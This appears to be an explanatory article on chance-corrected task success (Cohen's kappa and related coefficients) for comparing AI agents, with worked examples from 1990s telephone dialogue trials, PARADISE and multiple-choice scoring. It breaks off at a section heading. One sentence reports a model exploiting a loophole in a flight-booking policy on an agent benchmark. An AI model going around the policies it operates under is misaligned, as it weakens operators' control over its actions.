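# Chance-corrected task success (Cohen's kappa) for comparing AI agents on tasks of different difficulty

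## Why raw success rates cannot be compared across tasks

Cohen's kappa rescales a rate of agreement so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Evaluators of AI agents later used it to convert an agent's success rate, the share of tasks or questions it gets right, into a score they can compare with another agent's score on a different test. Here, "agent" means any system under evaluation, from the telephone dialogue systems of the 1990s to language models that browse, write code and use other tools.

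The same success rate can reflect different levels of ability when one task is easier to guess than another. Suppose an agent scores 60% on two 100-question tests, one true-or-false and the other with ten options per question. Random guessing would get about 50 questions right on the first test and about 10 on the second, so the agent beats chance by about 10 answers on the first and 50 on the second. If the agent either knows an answer or guesses blindly, then on the true-or-false test it knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80, getting half of those right, while on the ten-option test it knew about 56. Real agents also have partial knowledge, so their answers don't divide this cleanly into known and guessed.

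The problem arises whenever one benchmark mixes question formats. A model that scores 0.5 where guessing also earns 0.5 "has demonstrated nothing", according to *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines. The same score is above chance where guessing earns 0.25. *MuseBench* (2026) reports a "chance-adjusted accuracy" because its questions about audiovisual art vary in their number of options. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a study of what language models know about the numerical precision they run at, used two formats with three choices and one with two, and corrected each format for chance before averaging.

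### Chance, difficulty and cost

A success rate alone does not show how much of it could have been achieved by guessing, how much ability the tasks required, or how much time, effort or money the successes took. An old set of telephone trials separates these three questions unusually well.

Danieli and Gerbino, in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared two versions of an agent that gave out Italian train times. Both used the same speech recogniser, which was poor by later standards, and they differed mainly in how they dealt with mishearing. The cautious version checked what it had heard with yes-or-no questions before moving on. The quick version asked what time the caller wanted to leave from the city it thought it had heard, and relied on the caller to object if the city was wrong. In March 1993, twenty people who had never used a computerised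 telephone service made 85 calls. In May, fifteen members of the laboratory's staff made 63. Every caller tried both versions.

| Callers | Version | Success rate | Turns per call | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Cautious | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| Newcomers | Quick | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Staff | Cautious | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 09 s |
| Staff | Quick | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

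Both versions did far better with the staff than with the newcomers, although the agents and the kind of request were the same. The staff's calls were easier because the recogniser got 60.2% of their words right, compared with only 52.1% of the newcomers'. Random guessing cannot explain the difference. Each scenario named two of the 100 cities in the database, so an agent that picked two at random would almost never hit the right pair. The chance baseline, meaning the success rate to expect without the ability under test, was therefore close to zero for both groups, and subtracting it would barely change the cautious version's 19-point gain. The percentages are rough because there were so few calls, but both versions moved in the same direction.

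The last two columns show that the quick version needed little more than half the turns and took 37% to 42% less time. Some of that difference could come from failed calls, because the quick version ended the attempt after three requests for repetition and referred the caller to a human operator. The cautious version also let callers ask about fares and other train services, which lengthened its calls for reasons unrelated to caution.

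### Kappa as a measure of agreement

Kappa is a remedy for the chance part. Its original setting had nothing to do with machines: Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, describe it as a coefficient of agreement between two raters who assign the same subjects to a set of categories. The formula is

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of items on which the raters agree. P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every category as often as before but ignored the items. Kappa's numerator is the agreement found beyond chance, and its denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, interpret kappa as the proportion of this possible agreement that the raters achieved.

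The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example in which observers A and B each judge 100 subjects, and each answers "yes" for 20 and "no" for 80. They agree on 80 subjects. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of subjects and "no" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the agreement expected by chance, P(E), is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A third observer, C, answers "no" every time and also agrees with A on 80 subjects. But anyone who always says "no" would agree with A that often, so P(E) for A and C is 0.80 and kappa is 0.

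A kappa of 1 means agreement on every item. A kappa of 0 means that the raters agree exactly as often as chance predicts, which can still be most of the time, as with observer C. Negative values mean less agreement than chance predicts. A slightly negative value may be noise, but a strongly negative one suggests that something is reversed, such as a rater having swapped the two labels. The range from 0 to 1 has the same end points on every task, but the range below 0 does not, because the lowest possible value, −P(E) / (1 − P(E)), depends on the baseline. A test-taker who gets every question wrong scores −1 on the true-or-false test and −0.11 on the ten-option test.

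For the agent that scored 60% on both tests, the formula gives 0.20 on the true-or-false test, where the baseline is 0.5, and 0.56 on the ten-option test, where the baseline is 0.1. These values match the shares of answers the agent knew in the know-or-guess calculation. *MuseBench* and *FactoryBench* use the same formula under other names to compute their chance-corrected scores.

How large P(E) is depends on the categories. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, the 1996 article that made the case for kappa in computational linguistics, worked out three cases. Raters who choose at random between two equally common categories agree 50% of the time. With four equally common categories they agree 25% of the time. If there are two categories and both raters use one of them 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so that a respectable-looking 90% is slightly worse than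 chance. Carletta's target was a literature in which every group reported its own percentage and nobody could compare them. (Strictly, as Artstein and Poesio note, the coefficient Carletta recommended is a close relative of Cohen's, with a different estimate of P(E).)

### From two raters to an agent and a key

In the timetable trials, the cautious agent got more callers to their train, but the quick one took about half as many turns. In *PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), published in 1997, Marilyn Walker, Diane Litman, Candace Kamm and Alicia Abella of AT&T Labs observed that Danieli and Gerbino had no way to determine whether the higher success or the greater efficiency mattered more, and no way to generalize their result to other tasks. They proposed scoring agents by a weighted sum of task success and dialogue costs, with the weights set by a regression on users' satisfaction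 ratings. To make success comparable across tasks, they replaced the success rate with kappa.

Walker and colleagues use kappa, an agreement statistic, to measure task success by treating the record of the calls as one rater's work and the answer key as an expert rater's. Before a trial, the evaluator writes a scenario, such as a caller who needs an evening train from Torino to Milano. The correct values (Torino, Milano, evening, 8 p.m.) make up the key. After the call, the evaluator records which values the agent and the caller exchanged. Each recorded value that matches the key counts as an agreement. P(A) is then the agent's success rate, P(E) is the chance baseline, and the formula is unchanged.

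Carletta had already sketched a version of this. She suggested that where a better but more expensive method exists, researchers can treat its results as the expert opinion and count only how often the other coders agree with it. She also thought that there are no real experts for subjective judgements, a reservation that matters more for AI agents than it did for train times.

A mismatch between two human raters may be the fault of either, whereas scoring an agent against an answer key counts every mismatch as the agent's error. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy while working on a flight-booking problem from the agent benchmark τ²-bench. The model failed the task as written, but its solution was better for the user. An error in the key can also help the agent. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers may share a prejudice and agree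 while both are wrong, and an agent can likewise share a mistake with its key. A kappa of 1 therefore shows full agreement with the key but does not establish that the key is correct.

Walker and colleagues claimed that kappa not only removes lucky guesses but also reflects "the inherent complexity of the task", and so provides a basis for comparing agents that perform different tasks. They argued this from the formula. Their calculations use hypothetical data on a simplified timetable task, and they never compared agents on different tasks. The staff and newcomers in the Italian trials already give a reason to doubt the claim, since a task can become easier while its chance baseline stays the same. Whether the claim would hold up in a proper test is a separate question.

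### The more common kappa in AI evaluation

Most kappas in current AI papers still measure agreement between raters, the purpose Cohen designed the statistic for. Language models now grade much of other models' output, and researchers use kappa to check those graders against trusted labels. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness, Llama 3.3 70B matched the labels 66.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.283. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses, it reached 89.2%, with a kappa of 0.769.

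*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives a rule for graders that answer yes or no. If the grader and the human labels both split evenly between the two answers, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.5. The paper also describes the machine equivalent of observer C, a grader that always answers "no". When nine in ten correct verdicts are "no", this grader has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.

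Kappa is calculated the same way for a grader as for an agent compared with an answer key, but a grader's kappa helps show how far to trust its marks, while an agent's kappa helps show how well the agent did after correcting for guessing. An evaluation that relies on a model grader needs both figures. Readers also need to know which two raters are being compared to interpret a figure such as "kappa = 0.8".

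The usual thresholds for kappa also apply only to its use in grading. Carletta reports that content analysts generally regard a kappa above 0.8 as good reliability and accept values from 0.67 to 0.8 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds help a researcher judge whether a set of labels is reliable enough to use, but not whether an agent that books trains with a kappa of 0.7 is fit for public use.

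### The decisions an evaluator has to take

Walker and colleagues set out their method as a sequence: define the task and its scenarios, write the keys, run the agents, survey the users, compute kappa and the costs, fit the weights, then compare with other agents and tasks. The sequence has no step for choosing the chance baseline, because they supply a formula for it, and no step for measuring difficulty, because they expected kappa to take care of that. An evaluator today has to decide both. In order, the decisions are these:

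1. What counts as a success, and whether the key deserves its authority. The unit may be a question, a single value such as a departure city, or a whole task that the agent either completes or does not.
2. What a system without the ability would score. On a multiple-choice test the obvious figure is one divided by the number of options, though test-takers can find ways to beat it. On a task that calls for action, one way to find out is to run an agent that does nothing.
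3. How to average the corrected scores from tests with different baselines, and how much uncertainty to attach to the result.
4. Whether the tasks are equally difficult, on evidence other than the baseline.
5. Whether to fold cost into the score, which requires weights and a reason for them, or to report it alongside.
6. How much to claim. "Agent A is further above chance on its test than agent B is on another" needs only the first three decisions. "Agent A is more capable than agent B" needs the fourth as well.

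## Calculating kappa from an agent's task outcomes

Walker and colleagues show how to calculate kappa using invented results for two agents, A and B, loosely modelled on the cautious and quick agents in the Italian trials. Each agent takes 100 calls about rush-hour trains between four cities. The arithmetic is short, but the evaluator has to decide whether to pool different kinds of value in one calculation, and what "by chance" means.

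### Writing the task as attributes and values

Walker and colleagues describe a task by an attribute-value matrix, which lists the pieces of information that must be exchanged (the attributes) and the values each can take. The train task has four attributes. The last column gives the key for the evening trip from Torino to Milano.

| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to learn it | Key for this scenario |
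|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Agent | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Agent | Milano |
| Part of day | morning, evening | Agent | evening |
| Departure time | 6 a.m., 8 a.m., 6 p.m., 8 p.m. | Caller | 8 p.m. |

The matrix does not record how the agent obtains the values. The cautious agent's sample call takes 23 utterances and the quick agent's takes 10, but both end with the same four values and so get the same score. If the agent mishears a city and the caller corrects it before hanging up, the success score does not change. Walker and colleagues count the extra utterances as a cost instead.

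Real keys look much the same. In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker tested TOOT, a telephone agent that looked up American train times. Twelve users each attempted four tasks. One key had six entries: Philadelphia, New York City, the weekend, around 4 p.m., an exact departure at 4:00 p.m. and a journey of 1 hour 12 minutes. For each attempt, the experimenters took the first four values from the log of what the speech recogniser had understood. They took the last two from a web form where users recorded the train they had found, so a user's mistake on the form would count against the agent.

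The choice of scenario can also decide which agent has the higher kappa. On that task, mean kappa was 1.00 for the version of TOOT that read out matching trains three at a time and 0.65 for the version that gave only the earliest and latest before offering more. The train in the key was third of seven. Litman and colleagues had predicted this result, and they note that they would have predicted the opposite if the train had been last on the list.

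### Filling the confusion matrix

After the calls, the evaluator tallies the recorded values against the keys in a confusion matrix. Each column stands for a value in the key and each row for a value recorded from the calls. Matches fall on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of uncorrected mistake. The train task has 14 values in all (four departure cities, four arrival cities, two parts of the day and four times), so the full matrix is 14 by 14. These are agent A's results for the departure city:

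| Recorded value | Key: Milano | Key: Roma | Key: Torino | Key: Trento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milano | **22** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roma | 0 | **29** | 0 | 0 |
| Torino | 4 | 0 | **16** | 4 |
| Trento | 1 | 1 | 5 | **11** |
| An arrival city instead | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

Agent A got 78 of the 100 departure cities right, and nine of its 22 mistakes came from confusing Torino and Trento. It also got 77 arrival cities, 85 parts of the day and 78 departure times right. That makes 318 correct values out of 400, so its P(A) is 0.795. Agent B got 236 right, so its P(A) is 0.59.

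For P(E), Walker and colleagues use only the column totals, which show how often each value occurs in the keys:

P(E) = Σ (tᵢ / T)²

Here tᵢ is the number of times value i occurs in the keys and T is the total number of entries, 400 in this case. The formula describes a guesser who knows how common each value is and draws answers at random in those proportions. For a value that makes up an eighth of the entries, such as "morning", the guesser draws it an eighth of the time, and an eighth of the time it is correct, which contributes 1/64 to the sum. Adding up all 14 values gives 0.079. Both agents faced the same scenarios, so they share this baseline:

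Agent A: (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777

Agent B: (0.590 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

Walker and colleagues conclude that A is the more successful agent. The correction has hardly changed either score, because the baseline is so low.

### One matrix or one per attribute

The baseline is low because it assumes an unrealistically bad guesser, one that draws from all 14 values whatever the question and may answer "8 p.m." when the task calls for a departure city. Each attribute makes up a quarter of the key entries, so the guesser offers the wrong kind of value three times out of four. Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that using a single matrix for all attributes makes P(E) too small, and kappa too large, when agents seldom confuse one attribute with another. They mention that an evaluator could calculate kappa for each attribute and average the results, but their main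 figures come from the pooled matrix.

Their counts are detailed enough to calculate a separate baseline for each attribute by applying the same formula to that attribute's columns alone.

| Attribute | P(E) | Agent A: P(A) | Agent A: kappa | Agent B: P(A) | Agent B: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | 0.265 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Arrival city | 0.255 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
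| Part of day | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Departure time | 0.250 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.318 | 0.795 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Pooled matrix | 0.079 | 0.795 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Agent A's kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.70 and agent B's from 0.56 to 0.41. A's lead grows because a higher baseline lowers the weaker agent's kappa more. With a separate baseline for each attribute, A does about equally well on all four, even though its success rate is highest on the part of day.

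The average of the four separate baselines is four times the pooled one. In general, when every attribute occurs equally often, pooling divides the average baseline by the number of attributes. This is a serious flaw in a score meant to compare different tasks. Suppose one form has two yes-or-no fields and another has ten, with "yes" and "no" equally common in every field. Someone who tosses a coin for each field gets half of them right on either form. The pooled baseline is 0.25 for the short form and 0.05 for the long one, so tossing a coin gives a kappa of 0.33 on the first and 0.47 on the second, when both should be 0. On the train task, a guesser who answers city questions with cities would get a kappa of 0.26.

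Pooling has some merit when agents put values in the wrong slot. Walker and colleagues point out that a recogniser could mistake "Milano" for "morning", and their invented data include such cases. For agent B, 59 of the 164 wrong values belong to a different attribute from the one in the key. Most of these are mix-ups between departure and arrival cities, and 14 are between a city and a part of the day. For agent A, 11 of the 82 wrong values are of this kind, all of them mix-ups between the two kinds of city. Chance alone would produce about 300 such confusions in the 400 entries of the pooled matrix.

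A two-stage calculation, also suggested in the footnote, measures this kind of error separately. The evaluator first computes kappa for choosing the right attribute, then for choosing the right value within it. In the first stage A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.80, so B has some trouble choosing the attribute and A has almost none. For most purposes, the average of the separate kappas for each attribute is the better summary, because an agent rarely has to work out which attribute is wanted. The separate kappas are worth publishing too, because an average can hide an attribute on which the agent does no better than guessing.

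The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the values. If the key treated Torino and Trento as one place, agent A's kappa for departure city would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, since its most common confusion would no longer count as an error. If the key asked only whether the departure time was in the morning or the evening, A's kappa for time would fall from 0.71 to 0.64, even though its success rate would rise from 78% to 82%, because guessing would become even easier. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, proves for a closely related coefficient that some way of merging categories raises the score whenever there are at least three of them and agreement is imperfect. The safe approach is to choose the categories before seeing any results, based on what users need. Torino and Trento should stay separate, for example, because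 a traveller who needs one city cannot use a ticket for the other.

### Four definitions of chance

Walker and colleagues take their kappa statistic from Carletta's article, but they calculate P(E) differently from Cohen. Cohen multiplied one rater's frequencies by the other's, while Walker and colleagues square the frequencies in the key and ignore how often the agent gives each answer. Their formula is closer to Carletta's, but hers pools both raters' answers.

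Before 1997, agreement statistics used at least three definitions of chance in the same overall formula. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986) explains how they differ. All three assume that the raters answer independently. The S coefficient, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed in 1954, also assumes that a rater acting by chance uses every category equally often. Scott's pi, from 1955, assumes that both raters have the same preferences among categories, which the evaluator estimates by pooling their answers. Cohen's kappa allows the raters to have different preferences.

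In the table, n is the number of possible answers, kᵢ is the share of key entries with answer i, and aᵢ is the share of the agent's answers that are i. The last two columns show the results of applying each definition to the pooled train matrices.

| Coefficient | P(E) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/n | 0.779 | 0.558 |
| PARADISE's formula | Σ kᵢ² | 0.777 | 0.555 |
| Cohen's kappa | Σ kᵢaᵢ | 0.777 | 0.556 |
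| Scott's pi | Σ ((kᵢ + aᵢ)/2)² | 0.777 | 0.555 |

The choice makes no practical difference on these data. The values in the keys are fairly evenly spread and both agents use them in roughly the right proportions, so all four baselines lie between 0.071 and 0.079. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) observe in *The Kappa Statistic* that Cohen's method and the pooled one usually give very similar results, which is why researchers often disregard the difference.

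The definitions give different results when one answer is much more common than the rest and the agent favors it. For example, suppose two agents decide whether customers qualify for a refund. In a test of 100 requests, the correct answer is "yes" for 90 and "no" for 10. The first agent approves every request without reading it and is right 90% of the time. The second agent reads the requests and rejects 20 of them, 8 correctly and 12 wrongly. It also approves 2 requests it should have rejected, so it is right 86% of the time.

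| Coefficient | P(E), lazy agent | Score, lazy agent | P(E), reading agent | Score, reading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.72 |
| PARADISE's formula | 0.820 | 0.44 | 0.820 | 0.22 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.900 | 0.00 | 0.740 | 0.46 |
| Scott's pi | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.745 | 0.45 |

The lazy agent's score ranges from 0.80 to slightly below zero, and the ranking of the two agents reverses halfway down the table. The calculations are all correct, but each coefficient compares the agent with a different guesser.

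S measures how much better the agent did than someone who picks among the options with equal probability. The lazy agent scores well on S because it did far better than a coin toss. S is easy to compute and needs no information about the key, but an agent can score higher by knowing, or happening to assume, that most requests qualify.

PARADISE's formula compares the agent with a guesser who knows that 90% of requests qualify and says "yes" to a random 90% of them. This guesser is right 82% of the time. Always saying "yes" would be right 90% of the time, so the formula only partly corrects for the uneven answer key. The lazy agent always says "yes" and scores 0.44.

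Cohen's kappa compares an agent's accuracy with the accuracy expected if it gave the same number of approvals and rejections at random. If an agent approves everything, randomly reassigning its answers changes nothing, so its kappa is 0 whatever the answer key contains. The reading agent scores 0.46 because its 20 rejections catch eight of the ten bad requests, whereas 20 random rejections would catch two on average.

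Scott's pi assumes that the agent and the key give each answer at the same underlying rate. It estimates that rate by pooling their answers, then uses it to calculate how often they would agree by chance. This makes sense for two human annotators of equal standing, but it is hard to justify for an agent and a key, because the key should not depend on how the agent tends to answer. The lazy agent scores below zero because its constant "yes" raises the pooled share of "yes" to 95%, which pushes the agreement expected by chance above the agreement observed.

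### Choosing among the four

With S and PARADISE's formula, P(E) depends only on the test. Every agent that takes the test gets the same P(E), so the corrected scores rank agents in the same order as their raw success rates. Under Cohen's and Scott's definitions, P(E) also depends on the agent, so an agent with a lower success rate can rank higher, as the reading agent does.

Whether this is an advantage depends on the use. If the agent is there to catch the ten bad refund requests, Cohen's kappa correctly ranks the lazy agent below the agent that reads the requests, while S and PARADISE's formula rank it above. PARADISE's formula would also fail to distinguish the University of York's observers B and C. With observer A's answers as the key, it gives both 0.375, although C said "no" every time and has a Cohen's kappa of 0.

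Cohen's definition also has a drawback, which is that it can give a higher kappa to raters who use the labels in different proportions. Di Eugenio and Glass give two examples in which a pair of raters agree on 65 of 100 items. In one, the raters use the two labels in similar proportions. In the other, one rater uses the first label 75 times and the other uses it 40 times. Their counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 for the similar pair and 0.36 for the dissimilar pair (the values they print, 0.27 and 0.418, do not follow from the counts). The dissimilar pair scores higher because raters with different habits would agree less often by chance. Between two annotators, that difference may be an acceptable matter of style. But when one of the two is an answer key, an agent that uses a label almost twice as often as it should is making a systematic error, and Cohen's formula lowers the agent's chance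 baseline because of that error. PARADISE's formula gives 0.27 for both pairs.

Warrens reports that Brennan and Prediger found Cohen's kappa appropriate when raters know beforehand how often each category should occur, but preferred S when raters are free to use the categories as they like. An agent under test normally has this freedom, which favours S. Critics of S usually object that its value rises when someone adds options that nobody uses. If the train agent's database held 100 cities but the scenarios still used only four, agent A's S for departure city would rise from 0.71 to 0.78 with no change in its answers.

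That rise would be misleading if the agent knew that only four cities could come up, and fair if it had to find the right one among all 100. The evaluator therefore has to count the options open to the agent, regardless of how many the database lists. Walker and colleagues avoid the issue by calculating P(E) from the keys. When an attribute has unlimited possible values, they use only those that appear in the experiment. They offer their formula as an estimate for when the frequency of each value isn't known in advance. An evaluator who knows the frequencies can use them directly.

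Di Eugenio and Glass recommend reporting three numbers together: Cohen's kappa, the version with pooled frequencies, and 2P(A) − 1, which equals S when there are two categories. For an agent scored against an answer key, it is more useful to report the success rate, one baseline that depends only on the test, and the agent's confusion matrix. Readers can calculate any of the four coefficients from the matrix and see whether the agent gave the same answer every time. The paper should also name the formula, since "kappa" alone does not identify it. Practice varies even among studies that use PARADISE. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, followed Di Eugenio and Glass and used Cohen's method for their weather-information system.

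### Partial success within one call

Kappa for a whole set of calls measures the agent's overall performance, but Walker and colleagues also need a score for each call so they can relate success to what the caller thought of it. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, a longer account of the method by Walker, Litman and colleagues, defines P(A) for one call as the share of its attributes that match the key. P(E) stays at the value estimated from all the calls. A call with two of the four train attributes right therefore scores (0.5 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.46.

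| Attributes right | Kappa with the pooled baseline (0.079) | Kappa with the average separate baseline (0.318) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.19 | −0.10 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pooled baseline again gives too much credit. A call with only one correct value scores 0.19, even though guessing a value of the right kind for each question gets more than one in four right on average.

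Walker and colleagues count partial credit as an advantage over a measure that recognises only complete success. It separates near misses from total failures, which helps developers find what to repair. But an answer with three of four attributes correct may be useless to the caller. Someone in Torino who is told about an evening train from Trento can't use that answer to make the journey, even if it scores 73%.

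The confusion matrix does not record which mistakes fell in the same call, so it cannot show how many callers got everything they needed. Agent A's 82 wrong values could be spread over 82 calls, leaving 18 calls entirely correct, or concentrated in 23 calls, leaving 77. Agent B could have anything from 0 to 51 entirely correct calls. The matrices therefore don't rule out that B gave more callers everything they needed than A did, despite B's much lower kappa.

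An evaluator who cares about finished tasks should keep the result of each run and also report the share of runs with every value right. Chance affects this share much less, because a guesser would have to get the departure city, the arrival city and the time all right in the same call. The time determines the part of day, so that value needs no separate guess. A guesser would succeed in fewer than 2% of calls (0.265 × 0.255 × 0.25), so the corrected score is almost the same as the raw one.

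### Several right answers and better answers

Many tasks have more than one acceptable outcome, so Walker and colleagues let the key list alternatives. If a caller asks for any evening train, the entry for departure time might be "6 p.m. or 8 p.m.", and either counts as a match. For more complicated cases, they structure the key as a small relational database.

Alternatives also make guessing easier, so the evaluator has to raise the baseline. If two of four equally likely times are acceptable in every scenario, a random choice succeeds half the time instead of a quarter. An agent that is right in 78% of calls then has a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.71 under the old baseline. Squaring the frequencies in the key no longer works, because the frequency of the entry "6 p.m. or 8 p.m." is not the probability of guessing a time that satisfies it. The evaluator has to calculate, for each scenario,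 the probability that a guess matches any acceptable value, and then average those probabilities.

Agents can also give answers that appear in no key, such as a city the railway does not serve. Walker and colleagues add a row to the matrix for "all other values" to hold these answers. This row does not change their P(E), which they calculate from the columns. Under Cohen's formula, the row adds nothing to P(E), because the key never contains "other" and so the row's product is zero. Each such answer therefore lowers the agent's P(E) slightly, which raises kappa at a given success rate.

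The method scores a wrong answer and no answer the same. An agent that says it cannot help and transfers the caller to a human operator gets the same score as one that confidently names the wrong train, though the second caller may not discover the mistake until they are on the platform. Counting abandoned tasks separately distinguishes the two kinds of failure without changing kappa.

Kappa also doesn't measure how good a correct solution is. Walker and colleagues say they would like to give a higher score to an agent that suggests an express over a local train, or that volunteers useful information the caller did not ask for. Currently, both trains match the key and earn the same credit. The better answer may even lower the agent's overall rating, since finding it can take a longer call, and the extra length counts against the agent. They suggest either using a version of kappa for numerical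 values, which treats some mismatches as worse than others, or replacing kappa with a measure designed for the particular task.

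## Choosing the chance baseline for multiple-choice tests

The simplest chance baseline for a multiple-choice test is the success rate of picking answers at random. If every question has k options and one right answer, P(E) is 1/k. An agent with a success rate of 60% then has a kappa of (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47 on four-option questions, compared with the 0.56 calculated earlier for ten options.

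This baseline assumes that an agent that doesn't know the answer can do no better than pick an option at random. School examiners made the same assumption in the 1920s, and people who study exams have argued about it since.

### The examiners' correction for guessing

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace the correction to 1920, when McCall proposed scoring true-or-false tests by subtracting the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. In 1924 Holzinger described a version for any number of options:

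corrected score = R − W/(k − 1)

R is the number of right answers and W is the number of wrong ones. Random guesses on four-option questions produce about three wrong answers for every right one. The examiner therefore assumes one lucky guess for every three wrong answers and deducts a point for it.

Kappa with a baseline of 1/k is this corrected score divided by the number of questions. If the agent answers all N questions, then N = R + W and

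kappa = (R/N − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

= (kR − N) / (N(k − 1))

= ((k − 1)R − W) / (N(k − 1))

= (R − W/(k − 1)) / N

The second line multiplies the numerator and denominator by kN, and the third replaces N with R + W. For 60 right answers out of 100, the examiners' formula gives 60 − 40/3 = 46.7 points with four options and 60 − 40/9 = 55.6 with ten. Dividing these by 100 gives the kappas of 0.47 and 0.56.

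The two scores differ when the test-taker leaves questions blank. In *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, Frary (1988) gives the example of someone who gets 25 right, 12 wrong and skips 13 on a test of 50 questions with five options each. The examiners' formula gives 22 points, or 0.44 per question. Kappa counts the blanks as errors and gives 0.375. Crediting each blank with a fifth of a point, the average score from a random guess, raises kappa to 0.44.

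Kanzow and colleagues compared 21 scoring rules from a century of literature. Of these, only Holzinger's gives an expected score that depends on how much the examinee knows and not on the number of options. An evaluator needs this property when comparing agents on different formats. But the calculation assumes that examinees guess blindly whenever they don't know the answer, and that the options contain no clues. Kanzow and colleagues expect assumptions like these to fail in real exams. They recommend scoring answers as right or wrong and accounting for guessing when setting the pass mark.

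### Partial knowledge and willingness to guess

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible". People who don't know an answer can often rule out at least one option. In Frary's example, an examinee eliminates one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average this gives 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of 0.

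The credit for eliminating options depends on how many there were to begin with. These are the expected corrected scores per question for someone who narrows the options down and then guesses:

| Options left | Starting from four | Starting from ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Correcting for chance makes four-option and ten-option tests comparable for an agent that either knows the answer or guesses among all the options, but not for an agent with partial knowledge. Partial knowledge deserves some credit, but the amount depends on the number of options. An agent that can always rule out half the options and guesses among the rest scores 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten.

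Language models have partial knowledge of some questions they answer incorrectly. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analysed the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. When they ranked the models by ability using only the wrong answers, the ranking was almost the same as with all the data (a rank correlation of 0.943). If the models had picked at random whenever they didn't know the answer, their choice of wrong option would have carried no information about their ability.

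The other objection concerns people who decline to guess. Under the examiners' formula, a random guess and a blank have the same expected score, so anyone who can eliminate a wrong option raises their expected score by answering. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) concludes that omitting an answer never improves a test-taker's expected score, and it recommends counting right answers only. Many people still leave questions blank, and the evidence on whether this lowers their scores is mixed. In Frary's summary, Cross and Frary (1977) found that students beat chance on questions they had first left blank, Angoff and Schrader (1984) found no reason to believe this in large samples, and Albanese (1986) reanalysed the 1984 data and found above-chance answers in one phase of the study.

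A recent change in Dutch medical schools provides better evidence. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,914 students who took both an older test, which penalised wrong answers and let students skip questions with a "question mark" option, and a newer adaptive test, which did neither. Among students with the same score on the older test, those who had skipped more questions generally did better on the newer one, so the penalised score had partly measured willingness to take a risk. The effect was about twice as large in the first year as in the fifth.

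Willingness to guess varies between groups. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* found, in an experiment with practice questions from a history exam, that women skipped more questions than men when test-takers lost points for wrong answers, although they knew the material equally well. Nobody skipped a question when there was no penalty. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) found that after Chile dropped penalties from its college entrance exam, the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank. Gaps in performance also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

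The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* favour a fairly high penalty, because the measurement error it prevents outweighs the harm to cautious test-takers. Lord also favoured the correction, but under a different assumption from the one he dismissed. According to Frary's account of the published version, Lord assumed that people would have answered at random the questions they chose to leave blank. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well test-takers could have answered those questions.

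Most benchmarks avoid this problem by requiring an answer to every question, but it returns as soon as an agent may abstain.

### Tests with different numbers of options

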